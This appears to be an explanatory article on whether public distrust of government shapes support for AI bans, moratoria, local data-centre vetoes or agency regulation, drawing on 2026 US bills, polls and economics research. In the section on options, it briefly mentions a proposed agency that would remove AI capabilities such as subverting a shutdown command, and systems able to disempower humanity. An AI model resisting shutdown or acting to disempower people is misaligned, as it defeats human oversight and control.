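# Distrust of government and public support for AI bans, moratoria and regulation

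## What is being chosen between, and what trust means

A legislature can restrict a technology by prohibiting an activity outright or by setting up an expert agency to decide who may carry on the activity and under what conditions. An agency only works for citizens who will rely on officials they did not elect and mostly cannot check. Few Americans now trust the federal government, and American voters and politicians have begun to propose prohibiting parts of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. These facts may be connected, because people who distrust government may prefer a plain prohibition to a regulator with room for judgement. This idea is harder to test than it looks because there are several kinds of prohibition and several kinds of trust.

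### From no rules to a ban

Most proposals for AI fall under one of five options, and the simplest way to tell these options apart is by who decides about a particular system or building.

With no rules specific to AI, the company decides. The nearest current example is the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Congress had passed no statute on the matter by the end of November 2026, so a state law struck down in court would leave a gap. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so the administration does not present its goal as having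 no rules at all.

Under agency regulation, officials at an expert body decide case by case whether to permit an activity, and may attach conditions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a body in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The cabinet-level agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their lifecycle and supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command.

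A moratorium leaves officials no decision to make until a set period ends or a stated condition is met. The same bill includes a moratorium on advanced AI development that lasts until the new agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

A ban has no end date. The bill is named for its ban, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The sponsors define this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks (or that someone could easily modify to do so), or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

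A local veto gives the decision to a town, a county or its voters. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, took this power on November 3, 2026. Developments there now need voter approval if they exceed 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, did much the same for one proposed data centre site, if the project costs more than $450 million. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, also counted five full bans on data centres and three six-month moratoria among the measures that passed that day. Local voters have therefore already approved all three kinds of restriction, while the federal versions remain proposals.

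Bans, moratoria and local vetoes are blunt, in that they leave officials little discretion, but they are not necessarily strict. A six-month moratorium in a small Maine town is fairly mild. An agency with discretion over applications could still be strict if it refused every one.

A ban does not always remove government discretion either. Anyone can see whether a data centre is being built, but it takes judgement to decide whether software matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a federal agency would enforce that prohibition, so people who supported it because they distrust federal agencies would still be relying on one.

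The bill is also hard to use as evidence because it combines a ban, a moratorium and a regulator in one proposal, so a person who supports it has not chosen between them.

### Three meanings of "AI moratorium"

Americans use the phrase "AI moratorium" for three policies, and one of them is close to the opposite of the other two.

A ban or moratorium can mean a halt to developing more powerful AI systems, like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as coming amid calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. President Trump has resisted slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

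A moratorium can also mean a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop new construction nationwide, to force Congress to pass laws protecting the public from the dangers of AI, and the halt would last until it did. A House version followed in June 2026, and a growing number of counties have imposed their own halts. People could support the federal bill because they fear advanced AI or because they do not want a data centre near their home, and a yes-or-no question cannot show which reason they have.

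The moratorium on AI data centers proposed by Bernie Sanders and AOC would last until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. How temporary that sounds depends on one's opinion of Congress, and to someone who expects Congress never to act, it is a ban. WashU's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* reports that only 32% of Americans in a Washington University in St. Louis survey expressed high trust in Congress, the lowest share for any institution listed.

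Finally, the press has used "moratorium" for a federal bar on state AI laws, which is more clearly called preemption. The web address of the StateScoop news story *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) includes the words "state AI law moratorium". The term partly fits because some versions are temporary. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft with a three-year limit. But preemption restrains state legislatures and gives companies more freedom.

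Even support for preemption does not always mean wanting fewer rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan called instead for what she terms floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A voter who wants more regulation could favour that version. Answers to a survey question about an "AI moratorium" are therefore nearly impossible to interpret if the question does not define the term.

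### Kinds of trust

Pollsters usually measure trust in government as general confidence that government does what is right, but people trust some parts of government more than others. In a September 2026 Gallup survey, 67% of adults trusted their local government, 55% trusted their state government, and 42% trusted the politicians who hold or seek public office (Scribner 2026, *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*). So a person can distrust the federal government and still trust the town council or a town vote.

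Trust in the regulator is the narrower belief that the particular body in charge is competent, honest and independent enough to do its task. It also varies widely. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When So Few Trust It?* cites YouGov data from early 2026 in which majorities rated just two federal agencies trustworthy, the National Park Service (57%) and NASA (52%). The agency that Sanders and Casar propose does not exist yet, so people asked about such a body have to imagine it. Their answers presumably depend a good deal on whether they picture something like the Park Service or something like Congress.

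Public trust in expert agencies is also partisan. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked people whether they trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. The share who do rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The obvious explanation for such large, opposite changes is that the presidency changed parties during that period.

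Trust in industry is the belief that the companies will act safely without being forced to. Social trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted, and it does not directly concern the state. In the Gallup survey, 51% of Americans trust their fellow citizens to make democratic judgements, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 1974, when trust was far more common. This measure is related to social trust but narrower, since people can trust others in daily life but doubt their political judgement. It is still relevant to whether a local vote looks like a good way to make decisions.

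Quality of government is how impartial, competent and free of corruption a country's institutions are, as experts or indices rate them, rather than an attitude towards them. Public perceptions are a poor substitute for these ratings. Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports that this share rose ten points in a single year, with Democrats accounting for most of the rise. Institutions may well have got worse that year, but a change that differs so much by party also reflects something besides the institutions. Distinguishing quality of government from trust matters most in comparisons between countries, because distrust is accurate where officials really are corrupt.

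One person can hold these attitudes in almost any combination. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed in October 2026, complained that the president's approach amounts to letting AI companies do whatever they want. She has little faith in the companies or the president, and the lack of regulation frustrates her. A neighbour might distrust Washington just as much but trust the companies and want no rules. A third person might think well of government in general but expect the AI industry to capture any agency that regulates it. A survey that asked only about trust in government would record the same answer for Stewart and her neighbour.

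### Trust in the United States in 2026

The longest-running measure of trust is how often people say they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In the Pew Research Center's latest reading, from September 2025, 17% said "just about always" or "most of the time" (Bell, 2025, *Public Trust in Government*). The figure was 73% in 1958, and it has not exceeded 30% since 2007 except for one reading of 31% in early 2007 and another in late 2008.

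Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* that Gallup's measures of trust in the federal government to handle domestic and international problems, and of trust in each of its three branches, reached record lows in autumn 2026. The Daily Beast reported that a Fox News poll in June 2026 found 25% trusting the federal government, down from 32% a year earlier and the lowest in that series.

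The measured level of trust depends heavily on who asks and how. In September 2025, the month of Pew's 17%, a poll of registered voters with similar wording put the same two answers at 30%. That series, published by Napolitan News (2026), was at 24% in May 2026. Comparisons are informative within one series, but across two they mostly reflect differences between pollsters.

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults about AI in late September 2026 and published the results in October. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job. Yet about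 eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Many Americans evidently want the government to act on AI even though they have little faith in the people who would do it.

These results do not yet show that distrust increases demand for restriction. The poll covered the pace of AI and people's priorities, but did not offer a choice between a ban and a regulator. Party is also a confounder. In 2025 only 9% of Democrats trusted the federal government, against 26% of Republicans, and in the AP-NORC poll 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Distrust and worry about AI would therefore be correlated in 2026 even if neither affected the other. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Democrats were more trusting than Republicans (35% to 11%), so the same beliefs about AI could have produced the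 opposite correlation. A correlation from a single year of American data may therefore reflect which party holds the presidency more than any effect of trust.

### Measuring the effect of distrust

To separate trust from party, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts an answer from several traits at once. The standardised coefficient for trust is the predicted difference in answers between people who differ by one standard deviation in trust but match on the other traits. This difference is also measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. A coefficient of −0.10 for support for a ban would mean that people one standard deviation higher in trust are only slightly less supportive, and it would not by itself show that trust was the cause.

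A conjoint experiment measures choices more directly. People see pairs of proposals and pick the one they prefer from each. Features such as who enforces the rule and how long it lasts vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one adds to or takes from a proposal's appeal, and compare the estimates for trusting and distrusting people. The comparison between the two groups is not randomised, because respondents arrive with their own level of trust.

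Both tools are useful because support for an instrument and relative preference between instruments can move in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who trust the government, 70% support agency regulation of AI and 40% support a ban, while among people who distrust it the figures are 45% and 35%. Those who distrust the government are less supportive of both, but the difference is larger for agency regulation, so its lead over the ban is 10 points rather than 30. A researcher who asked only about bans would conclude that distrust makes people less favourable to them, while one who made people choose might well find that distrust shifts the choice towards the ban. Both could be right, because whether distrust changes how much restriction on AI people want is a separate question from whether it changes which kind they prefer when they have to choose.

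## Why distrust might favour bans, and why it might not

Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, argued in a July 2026 column in The Manila Times that high distrust tends to produce demands for more restrictive regulation and can derail an entire technology in a crisis. Her examples are the banks after the 2008 financial crisis and German nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when public opposition led the government to shut down the country's reactors. Woods warned that technology leaders who undermine trust in government may make Americans more resistant to AI.

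These examples mix two outcomes, since banks mostly got closer supervision while the German nuclear industry got a ban. They also mix two kinds of distrust, because the public had lost faith in the bankers at least as much as in the government. Woods adds that people who trust governing institutions are more willing to defer to experts and accept regulators' decisions. That is closer to a claim about which kind of restriction people prefer, which needs a different explanation from the claim that distrustful people want more restriction.

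### Why people might vote for corrupt regulators

The best-known explanation comes from economics. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers a model to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In the model, voters know that officials take bribes but still choose regulation.

In the model, families raise children to be civic or uncivic, and each child grows up either to do routine work, which has a value of zero, or to start a business. A business earns its owner between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Civic owners do no harm, but an uncivic owner's business harms everyone else, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. This harm, *e*, is greater than 1, so it always exceeds what the business earns.

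Everyone then votes on whether officials should control who may open a business. Officials come from the same population as the voters and cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. A civic official refuses all applicants, because the possible harm is so large. An uncivic official sells permission, and the most profitable bribe is 1/2, which civic applicants will not pay. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic applicant with a profitable idea meets an uncivic official.

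Let α be the share of people who are civic. Leaving out a tiny bonus that civic owners receive in the model, the total value of business to society is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)² × (3/4 − *e*)

Suppose that *e* is 2, a number chosen here for illustration. If nobody is civic, business is worth −1.5 without regulation and about −0.6 with it. All the officials are corrupt, but their bribes still price out half of the harmful businesses, so voters are better off with regulation. If everybody is civic, business is worth 0.5 without regulation and 0 with it. Voters favour regulation only when fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

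There are two equilibria because families raise their children for the society they expect. Without regulation, the small bonus makes it worthwhile to be civic, but regulation lets uncivic people buy their way into business and collect bribes as officials, so being uncivic becomes the better choice. A trusting society therefore stays civic and unregulated, while a distrustful one stays uncivic and heavily regulated, and in both cases people's expectations about each other prove correct.

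Regulation in the model is already close to a ban, because honest officials refuse everyone and only corrupt ones let anyone through. Aghion and colleagues assume that society cannot stop all business directly and has to rely on officials. If it could, a complete stop would be worth 0 in the example above, which is better than −0.6. They mention that a simpler model, in which regulation prohibits all production, would also have two equilibria. They rejected it because, without officials, it cannot explain why people who distrust officials want more government.

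The theory gives distrustful people a reason to want business restricted, and even to want a corrupt system made stricter. It does not compare a ban with regulation by a competent agency, because no official in the model can tell a harmful business from a harmless one. The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm, *e*. Aghion and colleagues note that if *e* could be below 1, society would prefer an entry fee to a ban.

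### Which kinds of trust the surveys measured

Aghion and colleagues tested the model with data from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The correlation holds after adjusting for income, education and population, but not among poor countries alone. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2009) found a similar correlation for distrust of political and legal institutions.

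The results for individuals are more useful here because they separate distrust of other people, of major companies and of civil servants. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale between individuals providing for themselves and the government taking more responsibility. People who distrusted others were 0.16 points closer to the government end, and people with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer. The difference for people with no confidence in civil servants was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero.

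That last number fits the model, in which people want regulation despite corrupt officials, but not the popular version of the claim, in which distrust of government itself makes people want more restriction. All these differences are small on a ten-point scale, and the survey question is arguably more about welfare than about regulating companies.

A 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, which asked about trust in the government directly, gives the popular version better support. People who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one. The figure was 4 points for distrust of other people and 8 for distrust of foreign companies. But a planned economy is neither a ban nor an expert agency, and someone bitter about life after communism might both distrust the new government and miss the old system.

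The end of communism is also the paper's closest example of a ban being lifted. Communist states had stopped almost all private enterprise, and their citizens trusted each other less than people in Western countries did. The model predicts that allowing business in such a society increases corruption and leads people to demand restrictions on business again. Between 1990 and 2000, the belief that competition is harmful grew about half a point more on a ten-point scale in these countries than in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and distrust of civil servants grew 12 or 13 percentage points more. Their economies also shrank in those years, but Aghion and colleagues report that the change in attitudes remains after adjusting for growth, unemployment and inequality.

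### Distrust of companies may do most of the work

Someone who distrusts strangers will often distrust both companies and officials. Distrust of companies should increase their support for government intervention, while distrust of officials should reduce it. Pitlik and Kouba (2014) raised this objection to the theory in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* and tested it on more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries. They measured support for intervention by combining the question about government responsibility with questions about state ownership and competition.

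On its own, social trust had no detectable relationship with this measure. Confidence in major companies had a standardised coefficient of −0.12, so people who trusted companies wanted less intervention. Confidence in state institutions had a coefficient of +0.02. If distrust of the state has any effect in these data, it slightly reduces the demand for intervention, which is the opposite of what Woods's claim implies. Pitlik and Kouba also found that people who distrust others may want less regulation if they trust the state even less than they trust companies.

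Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*, repeated the exercise with 113 countries, running a separate analysis for each country in each survey round, 289 in all. In every round, confidence in companies was associated on average with lower demand for regulation, while the average effect of confidence in government was close to zero.

The results behind that average vary widely. Confidence in government had a statistically significant effect in 123 of the 289 analyses. People who trusted government wanted more regulation in 57 of these and less in the other 66. Distrust of government seems able to push opinion either way depending on the country and the year, so a result from one country is a poor guide to another. In the United States, the partisan swings in trust suggest that a result may not even hold four years later.

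There are a few possible reasons why trust in companies matters more than trust in government. Czeglédi thinks people are more likely to judge companies by their intentions, and overlook the harm done when governments intervene badly, than to weigh the failures of companies against those of government. If they weighed both, trust in government should have an effect too. Pitlik and Kouba describe another possibility, which they take from the economists Di Tella and MacCulloch. Where people associate business with corruption, they may support regulations and taxes to punish business owners they dislike, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off themselves. The same wish to punish could lead people to support a ban as easily as a regulatory agency.

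Czeglédi also found that confidence in companies matters more in individualist countries, and the United States scores 0.91 out of 1 on his measure of individualism. If the pattern extends to AI, Americans' views on how tightly to restrict it should depend more on trust in AI companies than on trust in the federal government. Because many people distrust both, an effect of distrusting companies could look like an effect of distrusting government in a survey that doesn't measure trust in industry.

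Distrust might also make people's views more extreme in both directions. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. By implication, more distrustful people want either very little intervention or a great deal. Support for AI bans could therefore be high among distrustful people even if their average demand for regulation were about the same as other people's.

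### Rules that are easy to check

The usual argument for choosing a ban over an agency is that a ban is easier to check. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) formalised this argument in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, where they asked why governments so often forbid or limit an activity when economists would rather tax it.

Their simplest example is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A tax on Sunday sales would let people who really want a drink pay extra for it, but a shop could record those sales as Saturday ones or bribe the tax collector, and an inspector would have to go through the accounts to prove it. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past the shop. Passers-by can also complain if they see it open, but they couldn't know whether it had paid a tax.

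The formal argument compares what an enforcer gains from a conviction with what the conviction costs. Proving a violation in court costs the same under a tax as under a prohibition, but tax evasion also costs something to discover, while a breach of the prohibition is obvious. If the gain covers both costs, the tax works and is the better policy, because useful businesses pay it and carry on while harmful ones close. If the gain covers only the cost of proof, the tax fails but a prohibition still works. The prohibition stops useful activity as well as harmful activity, but it is still better than no enforcement if the industry as a whole does more harm than good. If the gain does not cover even the cost of proof, neither policy works.

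Glaeser and Shleifer compare prohibitions with taxes rather than expert agencies, and they take the position of a well-meaning government rather than a suspicious voter. Still, their argument carries over fairly naturally. An agency that permits AI systems under conditions creates the same difficulty as the tax, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has met the conditions or whether officials checked properly. A rule that neighbours can monitor would clearly appeal to a voter who suspects both the company and the officials.

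The argument that a ban is easier to check than a licence supports a ban on data centres much more than a ban on superintelligence. Data centres are easy to see, but a ban on superintelligence might be as hard to check as a licence.

### Giving distrusted officials less discretion

A related argument concerns distrust of politicians rather than companies. In *A Commitment Theory of Populism*, Morelli, Nicolò and Roberti proposed that when trust in politicians collapses, voters demand simple policies they can easily monitor. Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Shift to Commitment Politics and Populism*, developed the idea into a fuller model and tested parts of it in the United States.

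In the model, voters either bind a politician to a promised policy in advance or leave the politician free to decide once the facts are in. A free politician can adapt to the facts, but an interest group can also buy the decision, and voters may not notice. Voters always notice a broken promise, so it takes a larger bribe to get a politician to break one. As an invented example, suppose that keeping voters' support is worth 8 to a politician, that bribes range evenly from 0 to 10, and that voters notice half the time when a free politician takes a bribe. The free politician then expects to lose 4 by taking a bribe, and so accepts any bribe above 4, which is 60% of them. A politician who made a promise is certain to lose 8 by breaking it, and so accepts only the 20% of bribes above 8.

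A promise may turn out to be the wrong policy. Suppose interest groups want something different from voters half the time. Voters who are 80% sure of the right policy then get the wrong one 26% of the time if they demand a promise and 30% of the time if they allow discretion, so a promise is slightly better. If they are only 60% sure, they get the wrong policy 42% of the time with a promise and still 30% with discretion. On this theory, distrust should push people towards blunt policies such as bans mainly when they feel confident about what the government ought to do.

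It is therefore uncertain whether the argument applies to AI. Bellodi and colleagues list AI regulation among the subjects where voters struggle to judge whether a policy worked, which makes discretion riskier. But the same difficulty could leave voters unsure which policy to demand. Someone convinced that superintelligence would be a disaster has a reason to want a ban, while someone who is only uneasy about AI may not.

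Bellodi and colleagues also ran an experiment in February 2024 with 1,825 Americans. Half of them read a short text about research finding that politicians respond to economic elites and not to the general public. Reading the text lowered their trust in political institutions. It also increased their agreement, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, that politicians should try hard to carry out their commitments. It did not significantly increase their agreement that politicians should commit to clear policies before taking office, and their support for letting politicians use their own judgement did not fall.

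This only weakly supports the theory, because distrust should have made discretion less attractive but did not. The experiment was also about politicians in general. A politician can promise a new regulator as clearly as a ban, so people who prefer firm promises do not necessarily prefer bans.

### Why distrust could also count against a ban

A ban still needs a government to enforce it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, officials who sell permits are selling exemptions from what is nearly a ban. A neighbour who spots an illegal data centre still has to rely on the government to close it. People who think officials are lazy or corrupt have little reason to expect them to enforce a ban on a trillion-dollar industry.

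Distrust this thorough might lead people to want no rules at all. Pitlik and Kouba quote Glaeser and Shleifer's argument in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) that where judges and regulators are both open to pressure and corruption, it may be better to accept the harm markets do than to fight it through either of them.

The political scientist Hetherington gives a different reason to expect distrust to reduce support for government action. In *Why Trust Matters*, he argues that Americans withdrew support from welfare, food stamps and race-targeted programmes as their trust in the federal government declined, even though they had not become more conservative. In his view, trust matters most when a policy requires people to give something up for a benefit they may never receive. Foreign aid is a clear example. Macdonald (2025), in *Trust in government and American public opinion toward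 foreign aid*, found that Americans who trust the government are more willing to spend money on it.

The sacrifice can be ideological as well as financial. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* reports that trust in government increased support for tax cuts only among liberals, who have to go against their own views to back them. Conservatives supported the cuts whether or not they trusted the government.

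Applied to AI, this argument implies that the effect of distrust depends on what a person would have to sacrifice. Someone who uses AI every day or hopes to work on a data centre site would lose something under a ban, so distrust should make them less willing to accept one. Trust should hardly matter for someone who dislikes AI and never uses it, because they would give up nothing. A conservative who objects to new federal agencies sacrifices a principle by supporting an AI regulator, and so needs more trust to support one than a liberal does. In theory, distrust could reduce support for both bans and regulation, and which loses more support would depend on who is answering.

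Distrust of one institution can also increase demand for another. Around 1900, the United States began to rely on regulators for disputes it had previously left to the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) argue that this was an efficient response, because wealthy industrialists had subverted the courts and regulators were harder to subvert. Americans at the time had good reason to distrust part of their government, and the result was more agency regulation.

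The same could happen with AI if people who distrust politicians see independent experts as a way around them, and surveys on other policies suggest that some do. Bellodi and colleagues would expect the reverse, because in their theory voters who want firm promises also want to weaken the expert bureaucracies and courts that might block those promises. The two views differ on whether distrustful people see an expert agency as an alternative to the politicians or as part of the same elite.

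### When each instrument wins: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose an AI agency is worth +10 to a citizen if it works, because people get the benefits of AI safely, and −15 if it fails. A ban is worth 0 if the government enforces it, because it prevents both the harm and the benefits, and −15 if the government does not. The citizen thinks the agency will work with probability *p* and the government will enforce the ban with probability *q*.

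The agency's expected value is then 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 15, and the ban's is 15*q* − 15. The agency is better whenever *p* is greater than 0.6*q*.

| What the citizen believes | *p* | *q* | Agency | Ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use discretion well and enforce bans | 0.7 | 0.9 | +2.5 | −1.5 | Agency |
| Officials misuse discretion but enforce bans | 0.4 | 0.9 | −5 | −1.5 | Ban |
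| Officials misuse discretion and often fail to enforce bans | 0.4 | 0.5 | −5 | −7.5 | Agency |

Only a citizen who trusts the government to enforce rules but not to use discretion would prefer the ban. A citizen who distrusts everything the government does expects both options to go badly, but still prefers the agency because it has some chance of delivering the benefits. Most polls measure general distrust of government, which does not separate these two kinds of citizen.

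The result for the most distrustful citizen is sensitive to the assumptions. If an unenforced ban were worth −10 instead of −15, the agency and the ban would tie. That citizen might also trust the town council more than the federal government, as many Americans do, and so assign a high *q* to a local veto and a low *q* to a federal ban.

The stakes matter even more than the probabilities. The 0.6 in the rule is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, 15/25. If the harm were 990 instead of 15, the agency would be the better choice only when *p* was greater than 0.99*q*, and all three citizens would choose the ban, including the one who trusts the government. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may therefore prefer a ban for reasons that have little to do with trust. Researchers have to measure how dangerous people think AI is before they can attribute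 their choice of policy to distrust.

Trust in companies affects the value of another option, having no rules. Suppose this is also worth +10 if companies behave safely and −15 if they do not. If the most distrustful citizen in the table gives companies a 50% chance of behaving safely, the expected value of having no rules is −2.5, which is better than either the agency or the ban. At a 20% chance, it is −10, and both the agency and the ban look better than no rules. In this example, distrust of companies strengthens the case for restriction but does not change the choice between an agency and a ban.

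Most of these theories were not about bans, so some of the following predictions about the two questions are extrapolations from them.

| Theory | How much restriction people want | Which kind they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues: distrust of other people and of business | More, even under corrupt officials | No prediction |
| Pitlik and Kouba, Czeglédi: distrust of companies | More; distrust of government has little average effect | No prediction |
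| Glaeser and Shleifer on rules that are easy to check | No prediction | A ban, if violations are easy to see and someone enforces it |
| Bellodi and colleagues: distrust of politicians' discretion | No prediction | A firm commitment, possibly a ban, if voters feel sure of the right policy |
| Hetherington: distrust of government where a policy demands sacrifice | Less, among people who would give something up | Whichever asks less of the person |
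| Glaeser and Shleifer on subverted courts | More, if regulators are harder to subvert; none, if they are just as corrupt | An agency, if people see it as independent |

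## Surveys on other policies: bans, taxes and trust

Researchers have come closest to testing the claim in environmental policy, where governments use bans, fines, taxes and subsidies to reduce much the same pollution. Political scientists at the University of Gothenburg found that distrustful people tend to prefer tougher measures. Most other researchers found that distrustful people support almost every measure less, including bans. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions they asked.

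### Fines or tax breaks

*Reward or Punish* (Harring, 2015) used a 2010 survey on the environment, part of the International Social Survey Programme, that covered 45,199 people in 30 countries. Respondents chose the best way to get businesses in their country to protect the environment. Heavy fines for businesses that damage it were the most popular option, at 40%, followed by tax rewards for businesses that protect it, at 33%, and more information and education, at 27%. Only 26% chose fines as the best approach for "people and their families".

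Harring compared the answers with each country's quality of government, using expert ratings of corruption, law and order, and bureaucracy. The scale runs from 0 (Bulgaria and Russia) to 1 (Finland). In Bulgaria, Croatia and Russia, about half of respondents preferred fines for their fellow citizens. More than half of Austrians preferred tax rewards, compared with 15% of South Africans.

In a model of 28 countries that adjusts for national income, inequality and a communist past, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds of choosing fines over tax rewards by 0.40. If a hypothetical 60% of people choosing between the two picked fines in the worst-governed country, the model would predict about 38% in the best-governed one. Harring found much the same pattern for fines on businesses.

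The explanation, which builds on Aghion and colleagues' theory, is that people in badly governed countries expect others to cheat. When others break rules, people want stricter rules and heavier penalties, but they don't ask for a bigger subsidy when others cheat on it. Tax rewards also depend on officials to decide who deserves the money, which is a risk where officials are corrupt.

A person's own trust had a weaker effect in the same direction. Compared with people who trusted politicians least on a five-point scale, those who trusted them most had about 0.6 times the odds of choosing fines over tax rewards for businesses. For social trust, the figure was about 0.5. But answers to another question, whether people in government do what is right most of the time, had no significant effect. Harring suspects that those answers depend on whether respondents support the party in power. Pew asks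 Americans a very similar question, so the best-known measure of American distrust may be a poor guide to which policies people prefer.

Harring's study measures relative preference directly because it made people choose, but a ban was not among the choices. Heavy fines are arguably closer to ordinary regulation than to a ban, because someone has to decide which businesses damaged the environment before fining them. People may also reject tax rewards simply because they do not want to give polluters money.

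The survey also did not measure trust in businesses, which Pitlik and Kouba and Czeglédi found to matter more than trust in government. If companies have a worse reputation in badly governed countries, that alone could explain some of the preference for fining them.

### Regulation that costs nothing

In *Cooperation or Punishment*, Harring and Lapuente (2016) claim that individuals with low trust want more regulation but less taxation. They analysed World Values Survey answers from about 37,000 people in 37 countries, and measured institutional trust by combining confidence in the police, the justice system and the civil service.

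Each additional point of institutional trust multiplied the odds of accepting higher taxes to prevent pollution by 1.46, and the odds of agreeing with a statement about regulation by 0.84. Social trust had much smaller effects. Moving from the bottom to the top of its ten-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting higher taxes by about 1.2, less than a single point of institutional trust did. Harring and Lapuente conclude that confidence in public institutions matters more than trust in other people, and that this casts doubt on earlier work attributing the demand for regulation to distrust of businesses and other market actors.

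Harring and Lapuente draw on laboratory games to explain why people would want more rules from institutions they distrust. In these games, players can pay to punish each other, and some punish even those who cooperate. This is more common in places with less cooperation, such as Athens, than in places with more, such as Copenhagen. Harring and Lapuente suggest that distrustful people may similarly support strict rules because the rules hold everyone back, including people who would otherwise get ahead of them. Their survey cannot test this explanation.

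The bigger problem is that the statement about regulation does not mention a rule, let alone a ban. Respondents said whether they agreed that the government should reduce pollution "but it should not cost me any money". A person who agrees might want strict regulation of industry, or might just not want to pay. Left-wing respondents were less likely than centrists to agree, which would be strange if the statement measured a wish for regulation. They were also more likely to accept the tax. The simplest interpretation is that both questions mostly measured willingness to pay, and that people who distrust institutions are less willing. This would support Hetherington's argument about sacrifice more than a theory about punishment.

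In *Trust, Regulation and Redistribution*, Charron, Harring and Lapuente (2019) use a survey of 77,000 people in 185 regions of the European Union to argue that the effect of trust depends on the quality of local institutions. In their account, the better a region's government, the more its trusting residents favor redistribution and oppose rules that restrict markets. If so, trusting and distrusting people would differ most in well-governed places, and a finding from a badly governed region might not apply elsewhere.

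### Surveys that asked about bans

In 2016, the European Social Survey asked respondents in 23 countries to rate a law banning the sale of the least energy-efficient household appliances, higher taxes on fossil fuels, and subsidies for renewable energy. Kulin and Johansson Sevä (2020), in *Who do you trust*, used the answers to compare trust in what they call partial institutions with trust in impartial ones. The partial institutions are parliament, politicians and parties, which make policy and are expected to take sides. The impartial ones are the legal system and the police, which enforce policy.

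People who distrusted politicians, or the courts and police, were slightly less supportive of the ban, contrary to the popular claim that distrust goes with more support for bans. Trust in politicians affected support for the tax considerably more than trust in the courts and police did, while only trust in the courts and police affected support for subsidies.

In countries with high trust in the courts and police, people who worried about climate change were much more supportive of climate policies, including the ban. Where this trust was low, worry made almost no difference. A plausible reason is that worried people see little point in a law they do not expect anyone to enforce. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes similar results from an earlier paper by the same team and the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother. That paper found that in low-trust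 countries, even people who believed in climate change opposed higher fuel taxes. Davidovic's dissertation, *Public Attitudes Towards Environmental Taxation*, finds that people who favour government regulation in general are also less supportive of climate policy if they think their institutions work badly.

One result in Kulin and Johansson Sevä's paper does favour the Gothenburg view. In some of their models, people in countries with more social trust were less supportive of the appliance ban, as Aghion and colleagues' theory would predict. But social trust is trust in other people, and a country's average trust in government had no direct effect on support for any of the three policies.

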